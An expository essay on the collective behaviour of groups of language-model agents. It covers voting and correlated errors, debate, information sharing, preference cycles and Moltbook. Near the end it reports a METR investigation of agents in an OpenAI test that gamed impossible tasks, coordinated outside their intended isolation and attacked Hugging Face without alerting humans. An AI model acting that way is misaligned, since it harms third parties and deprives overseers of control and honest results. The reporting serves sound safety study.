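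Forecasts based only on the proportion of contacts who had shared the post treated these cases alike and often predicted the wrong outcome. When Baumann and Starnini also included the number of contacts, their forecasts closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network.

Small errors can also build up, because a forecast uses its own predictions as the starting point for the next round. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, analysed 9,455 recorded runs in which 32 agents revised their opinions. Knowing the neighbours' opinions made an agent's next opinion easier to predict in all 16 settings tested, but did not always improve the forecast for the group. In one contested scenario in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a test of a single agent overestimated the group's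 average by 0.18. Researchers should therefore check a forecast against some real groups, even when they have measured the members carefully.

The naming game is unusually easy to measure. With ten words instead of two, an agent with the same memory would have more than ten billion possible states. A coding agent that has read other agents' messages for a week has far more possible histories than anyone could test. Flint and colleagues tried a version of the game in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Interaction still created biases that strengthened as the group grew, but the researchers could not establish whether reversals also occurred.

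They also used only homogeneous groups in which any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) puts the same stored policies on networks, where agents meet only their neighbours. Forecasting the behaviour of a mixed-model group would require measuring each model's policy on the histories that the other models create.

The word "misalignment" in the titles of these studies can mislead. Flint and colleagues use it to mean a mismatch between the agents' initial preferences and the group's choice. They say that it does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. In this game, for example, it is not wrong for a group to settle on "her" rather than "his".

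### What the three views can claim

Individualists can draw the most support from these results. The mean-field equation contains only the members' policies and the way they meet, not any group beliefs or goals. Even the surprising reversals follow from how each agent responds to its own history. But the results support explaining groups through their members more than explaining them through rational choice, because the forecast depends on habits that the payoffs don't explain.

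Defenders of group agents can point out that a group may have a clearer preference than any of its members. A GPT-4o agent's first choice between "White" and "African" is close to 50/50, but 1,000 such agents always settle on "African". An economist who inferred preferences from choices would attribute a definite preference to the group, but couldn't infer one from a single agent's first choice. We can't tell whether such preferences are transitive, because the eleven word pairs never include all three pairings of any three words.

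A stable pattern is also not enough to make the group an agent in List and Pettit's sense. The group does not pursue agreement on "African" as a goal, and its members don't know that the group exists. It has no plan, spokesman or procedure for revising its judgments.

The results give little support to team reasoning, since agents that don't know they belong to a group can't ask what the group should do. Even if they could ask, the answer wouldn't tell them which word to choose, because both words are equally good. Repeated play and simple habits were enough to produce agreement. But people who think groups need their own concepts can still point to ones other than team reasoning, such as a convention or a tipping point, which describe a pattern across many agents.

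Even these concepts may depend on the number of agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a shared word counts as a norm only if the group could have settled on a different one under the same conditions. By this test, the word that three GPT-4o agents agree on may be a norm. But 1,000 agents always agree on the same word, so that word is not a norm, even though every agent has the same policy in both groups.

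## Does communication make groups of AI systems more rational?

Agents in the naming game could exchange only single words, and most of the agents in the social dilemmas could not talk at all. However, AI agents that work together usually send each other long messages. The main reason to expect these messages to help is that they let agents pool what they know, so the relevant standard is the group's accuracy.

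### What a vote achieves without any talk

To tell whether talking helps, we need to know how well the same agents would do if they voted without talking. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) covers questions with two possible answers. Suppose each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. Then a majority vote is more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

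If three agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. With eleven such agents, the figure is about 92 per cent. Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than its individual members when each is right less than half the time. If each agent were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three would be right 35.2 per cent of the time.

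Most of the gain from majority voting depends on the agents answering independently. Suppose that three agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, but that in 60 per cent of cases they all give one shared answer, and they answer independently only in the rest. A majority of three independent agents is right 78.4 per cent of the time, so the vote is right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.784, or about 73.4 per cent. This is 3.4 points better than a single agent, compared with 8.4 points if the agents always answered independently. Adding more agents could not raise the figure above 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 82 per cent, because they would still share one answer in 60 per cent of cases.

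### How alike the errors of language models are

In that example, 0.6 is also the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. We can therefore replace it with measured correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. With that correlation, three agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time would be right about 75.1 per cent of the time by voting. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured correlations of 0.464 and 0.382 for 15 newer models on two sets of questions, which would give 74.5 and 75.2 per cent.

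Kohli's actual panel did worse than this arithmetic suggests. Its members were right 67.5 per cent of the time on average, and the vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the best member's 71.8. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent ones, and that adding more judges could never raise this above 2.6. Some of the correlation may come from the test itself, which deliberately included sentences that people disagree about and counted defensible minority readings as wrong.

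The shared-answer example is too optimistic because it assumes that agents which don't copy one another are fully independent. Often they are all prone to the same mistake. Suppose three agents are each right 90 per cent of the time on three quarters of the questions, but only 10 per cent of the time on the rest, which are trick questions. Each is right 70 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote raises this only to 73.6 per cent, and adding more such agents could not raise it above 75 per cent, because a large group would get almost every trick question wrong.

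Real tests contain such questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones were more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8 per cent.

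### Agreement without truth

Perhaps the agents should discuss a claim until they agree on it. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved a result about two ideal agents who start with the same probabilities (a common prior) and update them correctly on different evidence. If it is common knowledge between them what probability each now gives to some claim, the two probabilities must be equal.

To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that the first agent gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.6. The agents' private evidence may not be common knowledge. But any evidence the first agent might have, given what is common knowledge, must lead it to 0.8, or that figure wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging over all this possible evidence, the common prior must therefore give the claim 0.8, given everything that is common knowledge. By the same argument about the second agent, the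 prior must give the claim 0.6, which is a contradiction because one prior can't give the claim two different probabilities given the same information.

People rarely start with the same probabilities, but copies of one model come close, because they have the same training and differ only in what they have read since. The other condition, that the agents learn each other's current probabilities, is harder to meet, since an agent may not be able to report its own confidence accurately. If two copies still disagree after a full exchange of views, at least one of them is probably reasoning or reporting badly.

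The theorem doesn't imply that what the agents agree on is true. Copies that start with the same false belief will agree on it, so their agreement is weak evidence. If three independent agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time give the same answer, it is right about 93 per cent of the time. If they share one answer in 60 per cent of cases and answer independently in the rest, a unanimous answer is right only about 74 per cent of the time, hardly better than one agent's answer. Even Kohli's nine different models were right on only 90.9 per cent of the questions on which they all agreed.

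Agents can also agree without pooling any of their evidence, so exchanging evidence can achieve far more than exchanging conclusions. Suppose two agents want to know whether two ledgers match on a certain entry. The entry in each ledger is either "paid" or "unpaid", with equal probability and independently of the other, and each agent sees one ledger. Whatever an agent sees, it assigns a probability of one half to a match. Each knows that the other must do the same, so they agree perfectly and learn nothing. If they told each other which entry they saw, they would know for certain whether the ledgers match.

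### Debate against voting

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, then spend a few rounds reading one another's answers and reasons and revising their own before a final vote. Debate usually beats a single agent. But three agents that debate for three rounds produce nine answers, so it is fairer to compare debate with a vote over nine independent answers.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting using 23 small open models on arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. On average, a single agent was right 80.4 per cent of the time, debate 84.4 per cent and voting 84.8 per cent. The agents wrote about the same amount in debate as in voting, but debate processed 3.4 times as much text because its agents kept rereading one another. Debate had at first scored 1.8 points below voting because long transcripts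 exceeded the models' limit on how much they could read. The deficit disappeared once the researchers corrected this.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) explains the result with a model of how agents persuade each other. In the model, an agent's opinion is like a bag of counters, say three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, and the agent answers by drawing one at random. It then reads five answers, each right with probability 3/5, and adds a matching counter for each. On average it adds three right counters and two wrong ones, so its expected chance of being right is still 3/5. Debate can raise or lower an agent's chance of being right, but doesn't improve it on average. Debate also makes the agents more alike, so a final vote can correct fewer of their errors.

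In the proof, each answer counts only as a vote. But an agent that can check arguments should be swayed more by good ones than by bad ones, and *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which debate can beat a vote. Real agents do correct some errors through debate. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, teams of three different models overturned 63.7 per cent of their initial wrong majorities, and teams of copies overturned 42.9 per cent. Yet a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models was about a percentage point more accurate than their debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate, with many gains and losses cancelling out. The difference in accuracy between debate and voting seems to be small in either direction.

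Giving copies of an AI system different personalities doesn't make them usefully independent. Ferreira and colleagues instructed agents to reason in distinct styles, such as that of a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and average accuracy fell to 81.9 per cent. Teams with nearly identical personalities did worst, so the instructions lowered accuracy rather than the variety among agents.

The pattern persists in a newer model. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) had four copies of Qwen3.8-27B debate graduate-level science questions. The group was right 89.9 per cent of the time and used about as many tokens as four independent agents, but was not reliably more accurate than a single agent. Every agent already had the whole question, so most messages contained nothing new to the agents reading them.

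### When each agent holds a different fact

Communication can help more when the agents know different things. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced hidden-profile tasks in 1985 to study this in people. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the group can't find the right one without combining facts that only individual members know.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one, four agents choose a place of refuge. All of them know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge,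 another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse after discussion (38.5 per cent correct) than people who had every fact from the start (60.4 per cent).

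Li and colleagues then forced each agent to disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so they had failed mostly because they didn't share them. This does not seem to be only because each agent assumed the others already knew its facts. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 agents on three tasks that their information might differ, they were right only 36.7 per cent of the time, and asking them to share everything raised this only to 46.7 per cent. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which added 34.8 points in groups of three and 0.6 in groups of seven, though the tasks were not the same.

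Newer models discuss better, but they still do much worse when they debate than when they just share their facts. On the same benchmark, He and colleagues found that four copies of Qwen3.8-27B scored 68.8 per cent after two rounds of debate. When the copies simply forwarded their private facts, they scored 95.9 per cent and used fewer tokens. One agent with all the facts and an equal budget scored 94.2 per cent, so splitting up the facts did no harm once the agents passed them on. Circulating the agents' comments along with the facts lowered the score to 88.1 per cent, because a bad argument could mislead even an agent that had every fact.

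He and colleagues also checked whether a group that forwards facts does more than pick the best of several answers. They gave independent agents, each with one member's share of the facts, the same number of tokens. At least one of these agents was right on only about 65 per cent of the tasks, so a perfect judge choosing among their answers would have scored about 30 points less than the group. This is the clearest evidence here that interaction can give a group an ability its members lack when they work apart.

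Organising the discussion well can achieve much the same. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that decides who speaks next and whether to ask for new evidence, a clarification or a challenge to the leading answer, but never answers the question itself. Groups of DeepSeek-v4-Pro agents were right 43.1 per cent of the time when they spoke in a fixed order, and 95.4 per cent when every agent had all the facts. With two versions of the controller, they were right 100 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the scores with the controller seem to come from fewer tasks than the others, and the controller uses extra computation to try out possible next messages.

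He et al. tested whether agents can organise themselves. Each of four agents could read only one message, but could give its reading right to another agent. In about a third of the runs, Qwen3.8-27B agents gave one of them enough rights to read everything, and overall accuracy rose from 49.6 to 67.7 per cent. A group whose designers chose the reader in advance reached 86.3 per cent at about half the cost, because the self-organising agents used roughly two thirds of their tokens on negotiating and waiting. Agents running four of the five other models tested never gave one agent enough rights to read everything, and those running the fifth rarely did.

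### Mistaken peers

Communication between AI systems spreads errors as well as facts. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examines a representative agent that reads the opinions of five peers and then gives the final answer. The researchers secretly instructed from zero to five of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools, and each had one correct answer.

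Most of the models withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply once there were three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time. More capable peers reduced accuracy further, as did longer arguments, even from a single peer. On questions about stereotypes where the text contained the answer, lengthening the argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by about ten points. The main experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to current models, though a reasoning model in the representative's role was similarly vulnerable.

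Following a majority can be rational. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the representative and its peers are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently. If four peers disagree with the representative and one agrees, there are four votes against two, and the majority's answer has about an 84 per cent chance of being right. A representative with no reason to distrust its peers should then change its mind. But in the first experiment the peers were copies of the representative, so it should have given their agreement less weight. At the correlation Kohli measured between different models, five peers are worth only about two independent ones. The representative could also have checked the arguments against the question. Being swayed by an argument's length is harder to defend, because a longer explanation doesn't make a wrong answer more likely to be right.

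De Marzo and colleagues' agents also followed majorities, but on matters of opinion, where neither answer was simply false. Here, by contrast, conformity measurably reduces accuracy.

### Promises that nobody has to keep

The agents in the hidden-profile tasks had no reason to lie, because they shared the goal of a correct group answer. When agents' interests differ, a listener needs a reason to believe a message. In game theory, "cheap talk" means messages that are free to send and don't bind the sender.

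One message is enough for the players to coordinate in Hi-Lo. In the stag hunt, a promise to hunt the stag is weaker evidence of what a hunter will do, because a hunter that planned to catch hares would make the same promise. But if the other hunter believes the promise, it is still worth keeping, because the other hunter will then hunt the stag too.

In a single round of the data-service game, talk should change nothing, because each agent still does better by defecting, whatever the two have promised. If the agents expect to meet again often enough, talk becomes useful, because cooperation is then one of several equilibria and they need a way to settle on it.

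Communication can also help copies act differently. In the earlier example, two copies succeed only if they take different tasks, and without communication or labels they do so at most half the time. They can do better if each first announces a random number from 1 to 100 and the one with the higher number takes the first task. They have a 1 in 100 chance of a tie, in which case they can draw again. Copies that receive the same input and use no randomness would always announce the same number, so they could never break the tie this way.

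All this assumes that agents aren't bound by what they say, but training could give a model a habit of keeping promises. If two agents always cooperated after both had promised to, and each knew this about the other, they would get 3 each even in a single round. Their promises would no longer be cheap talk, because training would have made them binding. But an agent whose developer hadn't trained it to keep promises could exploit these agents.

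### Failures of members and failures of groups

Some of these failures also occur in individuals. A person who reads the same news agency report in three newspapers and counts it as three sources makes the same mistake as an agent that treats its copies as independent sources. A lone agent can also start from a false belief or be persuaded by a long, misleading web page. Correcting such errors requires improving how each agent weighs evidence.

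Failing to share a fact is different, because every member may still reason well from the facts it has. Babu and colleagues' scores can be used to roughly separate the two kinds of failure. The gap between perfect accuracy and the agents' accuracy when they have all the facts reflects their reasoning. The gap between that accuracy and their lower accuracy after an unsteered discussion reflects how the group shares and uses its information.

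| Model | Right after discussion | Lost in the group | Lost in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 18.5% | 17.4 points | 64.1 points |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 14.9% | 48.2 points | 36.9 points |
| **DeepSeek-v4-Pro** | 43.1% | 52.3 points | 4.6 points |

The smallest model fails mainly because it can't solve the tasks even when it has every fact. The largest model can solve nearly all of them with every fact, so almost all of its failures arise from working in a group. Making the members better reasoners removes the errors in individual reasoning but leaves those that arise in the group.

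A group can lose information even when its members are perfectly rational. Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each has a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. If the first two agents both say yes, the third should say yes even if its own clue says no, because two clues outweigh one. Every later agent is in the same position. The first two clues are both wrong 9 per cent of the time, in which case all the agents will give the wrong answer, even if there are a thousand of them. Economists call this an information cascade. If the thousand agents had announced their clues instead of their answers, the group would almost certainly have been right.

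An individualist can explain the cascade by each member's evidence and choices. A defender of group agents may compare an unshared fact to something a person knows but fails to recall. On either account, testing the members separately would miss the fault, because an agent working alone has no one to share facts with. He and colleagues trained small agents on messages from their own group's discussions, using only messages that had passed an automatic check, such as whether the agent had stated all its private facts. In one comparison, the first round of this training raised the group's accuracy by 17.7 points but did not make the agents more accurate when they worked alone.

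## What counts as one agent in AI systems?

We can say that training improved a group but not its members only if we can tell the members from the group. This is easy with people, who each have one body and one memory, but harder with language models. A developer can start thousands of runs of one model at once, and each run normally begins with no memory of the others. Researchers who report what "the model" prefers have usually pooled answers from many runs, so a single model may look like a group of agents, although a large number of runs that share a plan may look like a single agent.

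### Circular preferences in single models

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open models four sets of comparisons. Two sets were factual, comparing US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. The other two called for judgment about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each set had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. They asked about every pair repeatedly, using four versions of the instructions, both orders of the items, and random letters as labels.

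The answers often formed a cycle. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A cycle like this could arise by chance. Researchers usually assume that a model has a single ranking based on a score for each item, and that independent random errors blur the scores. If so, a model that picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time, because the scores of A and C are further apart than those of either other pair. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the real answers fell short of this standard, and compared the shortfall with that of 1,000 simulated sets of answers based on a single ranking. The real shortfall was larger for every model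 on every task, even when the instructions and the order of the items were held fixed, though the difference was tiny for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

### How consistent choosers can look inconsistent

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. Condorcet's voting cycle shows how this could produce circular answers. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) describes three equal groups of people who never make a mistake but have different rankings.

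| Ranking, best first | A over B? | B over C? | A over C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, B, C** | yes | yes | yes |
| **B, C, A** | no | yes | no |
| **C, A, B** | yes | no | no |
| **Share choosing the first option** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A language model that picked one of the three rankings at random before each answer would produce the same row, and so would a single chooser with circular preferences that made a mistake a third of the time. We can't tell from the shares alone which of these produced them.

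A mixture of rankings can't produce every pattern, however. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If 90 per cent of the rankings put A above B and 90 per cent put B above C, at least 80 per cent must do both, so A must beat C at least 80 per cent of the time. In general, a mixture requires that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The shares in the table give exactly 1, so they pass. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 give 1.2, so they fail. Si points out that one chooser with a single ranking could still produce the failing shares if A and C were unusually hard to compare, as two insurance plans with different prices and benefits might be.

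Si reanalysed two experiments in which many people chose between snacks or judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people explained the pooled answers better than the difficulty of the comparisons did. But everyone knew that those answers came from many choosers, whereas it is disputed whether a language model's answers do.

### Does a mixture predict better?

Chawla and colleagues wrote the probability that a model picks item i over item j as

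p(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

The model uses ranking k with probability πₖ. It then chooses between the two items by coin toss with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses based on their scores in that ranking, θᵢₖ and θⱼₖ. The function σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. The researchers allowed up to five rankings.

Extra rankings will always fit the data they were chosen to fit, so the researchers used cross-validation. They divided the pairs at random into five parts and predicted the answers in each part using a formula fitted to the other four. A formula with unnecessary rankings should do badly on this test, because it will have fitted chance patterns that don't recur. In most cases the mixture predicted the held-out answers at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small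 or absent for jokes and city populations.

The next table shows the effective number of rankings, which is exp(−Σπₖ ln πₖ). Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while two used 90 and 10 per cent of the time count as about 1.4.

| | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1 14B** | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| **GPT-OSS 20B** | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
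| **Gemma 3 12B** | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| **OLMo 3 7B** | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| **Qwen 2.5 14B** | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| **Qwen 3.6 35B** | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

People's pooled answers in an earlier online experiment with the runaway car scored 2.57. By this measure, four of the seven models were more divided than the human participants as a group. About 59 per cent of the human answers fitted a ranking that spares children and pregnant women, and 26 per cent fitted one that spares doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, much like the most common human one.

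There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The highest are close to the limit of five, and on artificial data the method recovered five rankings less reliably than smaller numbers. The method also finds more than one ranking in most models for jokes and city populations, even though the mixture hardly improved the predictions on those two tasks. In the eight cells that show 1.00, the earlier test had rejected a single ranking with independent errors, so something other than a mixture must explain the inconsistency there. One possibility is errors that affect several items together, which the researchers say their method can't distinguish from a mixture.

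A language model can behave as if it had several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st in its main ranking but third in two others that together made up 41 per cent of the mixture. City sizes have only one correct order, so the disagreement reflects confusion about Denver's size, not different values. Chawla and colleagues call a language model a "parliament of thoughts", but they make a claim only about its behaviour, not that anything inside it corresponds to the rankings.

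### Sensitivity to the order of the options

The rival explanation is that models have no stable rankings to mix, and that their answers depend on how a question is asked. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this with seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being. They showed five models two short scenes at a time, each breaking a different principle, and asked which was morally worse. They tested each pair of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't need to repeat any question.

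| What the set of choices had to fit | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| **One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair** | 36 |
| **One ranking, followed at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair** | 8 |
| **A mixture of consistent rankings** | 13 |

This result may not contradict Chawla and colleagues, even though a single ranking did better than a mixture. The first test is lenient because it checks only which option is more likely, so shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 pass. The single ranking that Chawla and colleagues used as their baseline rests on a stronger assumption, that the errors are independent. That baseline is a special case of a mixture, because the items still end up in some definite order whenever random errors shift their scores. The 47 sets that failed the mixture test therefore do not exactly fit either of the formulas that Chawla and colleagues compared.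 Cross-validation measures which formula is the better approximation, and that could still be the mixture. The two studies also used different models, and Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off.

The stronger evidence for the rival explanation is the effect of changing the order of the scenes. Each model was tested at six levels of severity, giving 30 comparisons between the two orders. In 26 of them, swapping the scenes changed the ranking or the places where the ranking broke down. At one level, Grok ranked the breach of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, so this doesn't set language models apart from individuals. But a priority that depends on which scene comes first is hard to count as a member of a parliament.

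Wasson and colleagues also found that pooling can hide such instability. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the lenient single-ranking test and the mixture test. In all four averages, breaches of physical care ranked as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Yet Gemini had not passed the mixture test on any of its 12 separate sets. Averaging can produce a fit to a mixture that the separate sets lack, but it can't remove a fit that all the sets share, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture.

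This is a problem for the parliament too. Chawla and colleagues checked that no single ranking explained the answers to one fixed prompt. But they fitted their mixtures to answers pooled across four versions of the instructions and two orders, so some of the rankings they found may be specific to particular prompts.

### The model, the role and the run

Any test of consistency has to assume that the answers come from one agent. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes testing a model for consistency within a fixed role, such as that of a weather forecaster, since it is not clear that its answers should be consistent across roles. If a model answers some questions as a cautious insurer and others as a hopeful salesman, its forecasts may differ for the same reason that two people's would.

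The results for single prompts show that a fixed role does not remove all the inconsistency. A single run is a narrower unit. Chawla and colleagues asked every question in a separate run, so their data can't show whether a model changes rankings between runs or during a run. A money pump could show which it does. Suppose a model uses the three rankings in the first table equally often, and a trader keeps offering it B for C, A for B and C for A, charging a dollar a swap. If the model keeps the ranking A, B, C throughout a run, it will pay for at most two swaps and then refuse to give up A. If it draws a new ranking before every answer, it will accept about two thirds of all offers for as long as the trader keeps making them.

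In the first case, each run is a consistent agent and the model is a population of such agents. In the second, each run is an inconsistent agent, even though each of its answers came from a consistent ranking. Pooled answers to separate questions would look the same in both cases.

The run is also a natural unit when an AI agent works for days, keeps notes and deals with others. In 2026, researchers could for the first time watch very large numbers of such agents interact outside small experiments, and ask whether anything larger than a run should count as an agent.

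### Moltbook, a crowd of agents

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Like Reddit users, the agents write posts in topic-based communities and comment and vote on one another's posts. People set up the agents and give them instructions.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents, from Moltbook's opening to 6 October. In aggregate, this activity resembles activity on human sites in several ways. A few posts attract huge numbers of comments while most get hardly any. The rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as it does on Twitter. However, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

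Such regularities are weak evidence of a society. If a site shows new and popular posts first, comments will tend to concentrate on a few recent ones, whoever is commenting. Researchers have to follow individual agents over time to find out whether the agents affect one another.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, did this for roughly the first three weeks, when the site had more than two million registered accounts. They call the result "interaction without influence". The site's average subject matter soon stabilized, but individual posts stayed as varied as before. Agents did not adapt their posts to the reactions they got or to the agents they talked with. No account or post kept a lasting following, and the influential figures that agents named on the site often did not exist. Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers and frequent contact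 are not enough to make agents adapt to a society. Their study ended in February, so it can't rule out that the agents that stayed on began to influence one another later.

The number of independent agents is also unclear. De Marzo and colleagues report that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people controlling 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to check that an account was an AI agent acting on its own. The human-like totals may therefore partly reflect what people told their agents to do. The lack of influence may have a similar cause, since an agent with fixed instructions has little room to adapt.

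### A message board with a common aim

The other case began in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

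Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they shared the aim of finding a general way to get a passing score anyway. A solution found by one would help the rest.

They also divided up the work. An early organiser handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Agents called themselves owners of shared files and posted HOLD or VETO to stop others from acting. When one owner fell silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. These practices sometimes failed. One agent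 allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky step, and others ignored holds or overwrote shared work.

Some agents risked their own tasks to help the others. Certain experiments gave a result only after the agent running them had permanently stopped, so that agent could not use it. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mostly agents with little budget left. One volunteer with a large budget explained, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another wrote, "We should obey collective." A third planned a risky experiment but called it off because the likely benefit did not justify the danger to its own score. METR saw no sign of agents living off the others' work, in contrast to the social-dilemma experiments with orchards and polluted rivers.

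Few agents dissented. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when it began, over 90 per cent joined in. One explained: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. One agent asked the board whether it might email a researcher for data, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulative. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

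The investigators could not read everything themselves and relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents in the incident were coordinated. One researcher told them that the agents in the incident had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so their readiness to help may have come from training rather than from their exchanges on the board.

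### Is either of them a group agent?

List asks whether a group has beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them. Moltbook has none of these. Its agents have no common goal, and they don't act on any record of what "Moltbook" as a whole thinks. The site has over a hundred times as many users as the message board had agents, but in List's terms they are closer to pedestrians on a street than to a company. A hidden group within the site might be a better candidate. If one person runs 88 accounts with the same instructions and a shared purpose, those accounts could amount to one agent.

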